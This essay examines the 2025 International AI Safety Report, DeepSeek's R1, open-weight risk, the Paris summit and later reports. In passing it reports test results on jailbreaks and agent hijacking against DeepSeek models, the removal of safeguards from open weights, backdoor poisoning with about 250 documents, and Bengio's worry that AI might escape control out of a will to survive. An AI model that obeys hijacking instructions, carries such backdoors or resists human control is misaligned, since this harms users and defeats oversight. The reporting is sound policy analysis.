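The choice of comparison makes a large difference. If V3 was about as good as Gemini Ultra, which Google had announced a year earlier, the trend would predict a cost of about $49 million, almost nine times what DeepSeek reported. Sonnet is probably the fairer comparison, because it was newer and Gemini Ultra may have been unusually inefficient. But it is reasonable to believe that DeepSeek was ahead of the trend.

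*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides better evidence that the reported cost is plausible. It applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million hours of processor time, close to DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million. V3's reported cost therefore fits the known relationship between a model's size, data and cost. The calculation does not test whether V3 performed unusually well for its cost.

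Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the restrictions may have accelerated China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, and that its engineers were simply very talented. If DeepSeek really had the reported 50,000 chips, his argument is stronger, although the company did work hard on efficiency.

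A reader commenting on a repost of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised a different objection, that Amodei had treated R1 as essentially a copy of o1 and passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind a well-known reasoning test considered significantly more important. This is a good point, because OpenAI had kept its method secret, while DeepSeek showed publicly that a model could learn to reason from checkable answers alone. Other companies could copy DeepSeek's method, whatever V3 had cost.

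Amodei accepted that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. But he called the drop in Nvidia's shares baffling, because companies usually spend such savings on training better models. The experts had made a similar point about energy, where greater efficiency often increases total consumption. The largest training runs have since become more expensive, which suggests that Amodei was right about how companies use the savings.

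### Open weights and marginal risk

The experts wrote their analysis of open-weight models without knowing of R1, but it applies to R1 almost unchanged. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, because other people have their own copies. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. Users can remove a model's safeguards or train it further for harmful purposes. If the developer fixes a flaw, users don't have to install the new version.

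The report also describes considerable benefits of open models. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed. Speakers of minority languages can adapt it, and small companies can build products that they could not otherwise afford. The effect on competition is less clear. Open models probably help companies that make applications, but they may also strengthen a large developer whose model becomes the standard.

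To weigh these benefits and dangers, the experts recommended assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. The chatbots of 2023 were little better than the internet for planning a biological attack, so releasing a similar model would have added little risk of one. Open image generators, by contrast, had led to a significant increase in fake sexual images, including images of children.

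R1 offered few new abilities compared with o1, but people could run it without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring. It was much better at reasoning than earlier open models. R1 did worse than o1 on science and factual questions, so o1's "medium" rating for biological risk does not automatically apply to it. The rating was still a good reason to test R1 carefully before release.

The experts also warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If regulators consider only marginal risk, the risk each new model adds compared with the previous one, every step can look acceptable while the total risk becomes very large. Ten releases that each increase a risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6. Regulators therefore need to decide in advance how much total risk they will tolerate, but the experts did not say where to set that limit.

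DeepSeek later acknowledged some of these dangers in its revised paper. Guo and colleagues wrote that attackers could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could remove its protections. They rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, similar to GPT-4o's, and superior with a separate risk control system. But people who download the weights can leave that system out.

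U.S. government tests found much weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

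The government had an interest in the result, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI dominates. Differences this large are still hard to dismiss. They show that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, but safeguards are only part of marginal risk. The tests did not establish how much more the answers would help someone do harm than other sources would. They also did not show that open weights made the safeguards poor, since a developer can train an open model to refuse more often, even if determined users can undo the training.

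The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's best model trailed the best American one on almost every test. An American model of similar performance also cost 35% less to use, on average. DeepSeek's price advantage had therefore been short-lived, as one would expect if costs were falling quickly everywhere, but its influence lasted longer. Downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, and other Chinese developers' models had spread as well.

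The 2026 edition repeated that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily than those of closed models. It also stressed that people can run open-weight models without monitoring, which makes misuse harder to prevent or trace. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments may therefore have less than a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

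## Press coverage, the Paris summit and the report since

Bengio published the report two days after the fall in technology shares and twelve days before the Paris summit. Journalists covered the 298-page report in a week when DeepSeek dominated the news, and they opened their stories in very different ways.

### What the news stories led with

The Associated Press article *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say* opens with the most frightening possibilities: widespread job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok". Further down, the reporters were more careful, noting that nobody knew how well AI-generated plans for biological weapons dealt with the practical difficulties, and that researchers disagreed about jobs. They also quoted Bengio as saying that the experts disagreed about the future, with some scenarios "very beneficial" and others "terrifying".

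Euronews' *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* is largely the same text, so the two stories reflect one news agency's judgement of what mattered. The editors softened "running amok" to society losing control of the technology, but cut the interview with Bengio, including his account of the disagreement.

The Guardian led with DeepSeek and Bengio's concern about a closer race. Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* opened with the report's role in diplomacy and the high uncertainty about many of the threats. This was probably the fairest opening, because the experts had not taken a position on how fast AI would advance.

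The Associated Press also wrote that 30 countries, including the United States and China, "backed" the report, and called this rare cooperation between the two rivals. "Backed" suggests that governments agreed with the findings, but they had only nominated members of an advisory panel, and none had approved the text. The United States had made its nomination under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump had been in office for nine days when the report came out. The two countries did cooperate to the extent that an American official and a Chinese academic sat on the same panel, but they sat as advisers and committed neither government to anything.

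The news agency AFP covered Bengio's presentation of the report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, on 6 February. The Standard in Kenya published the AFP story as *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). Bengio told the audience that AI systems might escape human control, perhaps out of "their own will to survive", and that the possibility of humanity disappearing within ten years scared him most. He also called for heavier international regulation.

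These were Bengio's own views. The experts had disagreed sharply about loss of control, and their mandate did not allow them to recommend regulation. Bengio was free to speak for himself, but he did so while presenting the report, and the headline attributed the warning to it. Readers could easily have concluded that about 100 experts shared his fears.

### DeepSeek and the race

Bengio also warned about DeepSeek in interviews and speeches. The report covers R1 in only one sentence, in the Chair's note. The experts had written more generally that competitive pressure can lead companies to give risk management less priority, and Bengio applied this point to DeepSeek.

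The argument depends on the size of the leader's advantage. A company two years ahead can spend three extra months testing a model and still release it first. If a rival is only three months behind, the company could lose its lead by waiting that long. The rival faces the same choice, so both may cut their testing even if both would rather be careful. Bengio told Sky News that military and economic races lead people to cut corners on ethics, responsibility and safety, and that this was "unavoidable" (Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*). At the ENS he said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race".

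He was also concerned about open weights. In VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he called cheap, downloadable models a "double-edged sword" because more people can afford to use them, but terrorists could use them for disinformation, cyberattacks or even biological weapons.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He told Clarke that if the United States closed off its AI research, innovation would happen elsewhere, as DeepSeek had shown. Patrick Vallance, the British science minister, similarly thought it unlikely that one company or nation would dominate.

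This is a good answer to fears of a monopoly, but it does not answer Bengio, who already assumes that nobody has a secure lead. More competitors could make the race worse. LeCun's stronger reply was that language models were not really intelligent, and that no machine understood the physical world nearly as well as a house cat. If he was right, careless testing would do limited damage for the time being. But he also expected AI to have some aspects of human-level intelligence within three to five years, which would leave little time to improve testing.

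Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, defended open models on safety grounds during a panel with Bengio in Paris. She argued that openness gives people a better chance to find and fix problems, and that the technology giants' secrecy makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

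BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* leads with Fu Ying teasing Bengio about his "very, very long" report. The Chinese translation was about 400 pages long, and she had not finished it. Her own university's account, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), omits the joke. In it, she said the report had received much attention in China and praised its point that the choices of societies and governments would determine the outcome. The two accounts agree on the argument about open models, including Bengio's concession.

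Fu Ying and Bengio could both be right, because openness helps most with faults that users want fixed, such as wrong answers, and least with dangers that come from the users themselves.

Later events suggest that "unavoidable" was too strong. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards against biological misuse even though their rivals were catching up. But DeepSeek, the company that did most to popularise powerful open models, has moved towards Bengio's position on open weights. On 3 December 2026 it announced plans to set criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). It now apparently accepts that some models could be too dangerous to release to everyone.

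### The summit of 10 and 11 February

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris and chaired it with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. The first meeting in the series had been called the AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" as the adoption of AI, and Macron's message as optimism rather than risk management. DeepSeek probably strengthened this emphasis. In the weeks before the summit, governments had begun to rally around their national AI companies, partly in response to R1.

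Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. He promoted France's nuclear power as a reason to build data centres there, adapting Trump's slogan about oil drilling to "Plug, baby, plug". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced a €200 billion fund for European AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told delegates that the biggest risk could be missing out. OpenAI executives said that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in attracting data centres than in discussing safety (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025)).

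On the summit's second day, JD Vance, the American vice president, told the other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes his best-known line, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance also attacked excessive regulation and warned against working with authoritarian regimes on AI, which many people took as a reference to China.

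When the report came out, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised it in the UK government's press release, calling safety "a crucial foundation" for trust in AI and asking for the work to continue in the long term. But in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the summit's organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room, and that other groups had to arrange talks on security threats in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* gives a similar account and adds that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

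Both writers were strong critics of the summit, but more neutral sources broadly support them. A summit summary in the library of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's approach to safety, which favoured "tools not rules". Bengio's best-documented public appearances were at side events. He spoke at the ENS before the summit, on the panel with Fu Ying, and on the second day at a conference on AI evaluation organised by Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, with Microsoft and two other partners. Interested delegates had several chances to hear about the report but had to seek them out.

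### What the governments signed

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the final statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The full text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the voluntary commitments that came out of them. It does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, or any of its findings.

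The signatories listed "safe" and "trustworthy" among the qualities AI should have, and wrote that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". But the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They said nothing specific about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

They paid much more attention to what the experts had called systemic risks. They wanted to avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on jobs, reduce its energy use and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The report had a good deal of evidence on all of these, so governments could have cited it without taking a position on human extinction. The overlap is only weak evidence that the report influenced them, because these were already familiar political concerns.

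The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft sent to delegations on 7 February, already left out any mention of the report. The final wording is almost the same.

American pressure is one possible explanation. According to RUSI, the Times reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the UN. If so, France accepted only part of this, since the final text omits existential risk but refers to UN resolutions and a new observatory on AI's energy impact. Even a ban on all three subjects would not have prevented the signatories from citing the report.

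The United States did not sign the statement, and commentators widely suspected that this was partly because of its language on diversity and inclusion. The UK, which had paid for much of the work on the report, also refused. Its government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not sign either: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

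### Did the report influence the summit?

Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take AI much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, called the report well done and said France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss it. Knott, in *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, told an audience in New Zealand that the report was meant to inform discussion in Paris, but that this "didn't happen".

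Some people were glad, including MacCarthy (2025), who in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* saw the summit as a chance to marginalise "so-called existential risks" for good. But most of the report concerns other dangers, so this is not a good reason to neglect it. Scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions were already harming people, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms was also notably muted in Paris.

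A better defence of the report is that shared evidence takes a long time to influence governments, so nobody should have expected a survey of research to change national policies in the twelve days before the summit. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments took another 25 years to reach the Paris climate agreement. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, made a similar point about the summit. She told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official actions did not produce tangible progress.

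The defence is reasonable but hard to test, since its supporters can always ask for more time. It also fits AI less well than it fits climate change, because evidence that takes decades to influence policy would be of little use against the sudden advances that create the experts' evidence dilemma.

The report therefore had little immediate effect on what governments agreed at the summit, though officials may still have taken it into account at home, where much of the relevant policy is made.

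### The Key Updates

In January 2025 the UK government promised to keep running the secretariat until the report had a suitable permanent home, with Bengio staying on as Chair for the rest of the year. Events soon made a yearly report look too slow, so Bengio and his colleagues began publishing short Key Updates between editions.

The First Key Update, in October 2025, covered capabilities and risks, including reasoning models' progress in mathematics, programming and independent work, and new evidence that such systems were becoming harder to monitor and control. The Chair's note had dealt with these models in haste, but nine months after R1's release the experts could review them properly.

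The Second Key Update, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. Thirteen people wrote it, fewer than half as many as wrote the first full report. Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models were now less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap had narrowed, while methods for reducing their risks remained immature. They also reported that an attacker could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data. Some research suggested that this number did not depend much on the model's size, so building a larger model would not protect a developer.

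The updates reduce but do not remove the delay that meant o3 and R1 were covered in the Chair's note instead of the main text. Each update covers only a few subjects, so a government that wants a complete assessment still has to wait for the full edition.

### The second edition and the American withdrawal

Bengio published the second edition on 3 February 2026, before that month's AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The experts found that AI was improving faster than many of them had expected, and that methods of managing its risks were "improving but insufficient". Some systems now matched or exceeded human experts on tests relevant to biological weapons, such as finding faults in virology experiments.

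More than 100 experts took part in the 2026 edition, and the organisers described its backing more precisely than the press had a year earlier. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the edition as backed by an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date, although Munga was not a neutral observer because he had been a senior adviser on the November update.

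The United States did not support the report this time, though China and the UK still did. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the contents. The US government was also leaving other international arrangements, and had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

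The decision had little practical effect, because Bengio had never needed any government's approval. It mattered more as a signal, since most of the leading AI companies are American. The Associated Press wrote in January 2025 that the report was meant to continue through changes of government, including Trump's return. The report did continue, but the rare cooperation the story described lasted about a year.

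### The UN panel

The governments in Paris reaffirmed in their statement a commitment to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the UN. The UN General Assembly created it later in 2025. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. According to Mila, its 40 experts come from 37 countries and work in a personal capacity.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The *Preliminary Report* also restates the evidence dilemma in almost the same terms as the 2025 report.

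The panel covers more than Bengio's original group did. It assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and its seven subjects include human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. Like the earlier experts, its members make no policy recommendations and leave out military uses. They found the evidence on AI's macroeconomic effects and environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions.

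Governments agreed to create the UN panel in the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, four months before the International AI Safety Report came out, so the panel was not a result of the report. But Bengio had tested a way of working on the report, and the new panel gave him a much larger official audience. The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva that July for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the panel's findings as a common starting point (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

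The panel's next report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the same year, Switzerland will host the next meeting in the series that began at Bletchley. That meeting would be the natural occasion for a third edition of the International AI Safety Report.
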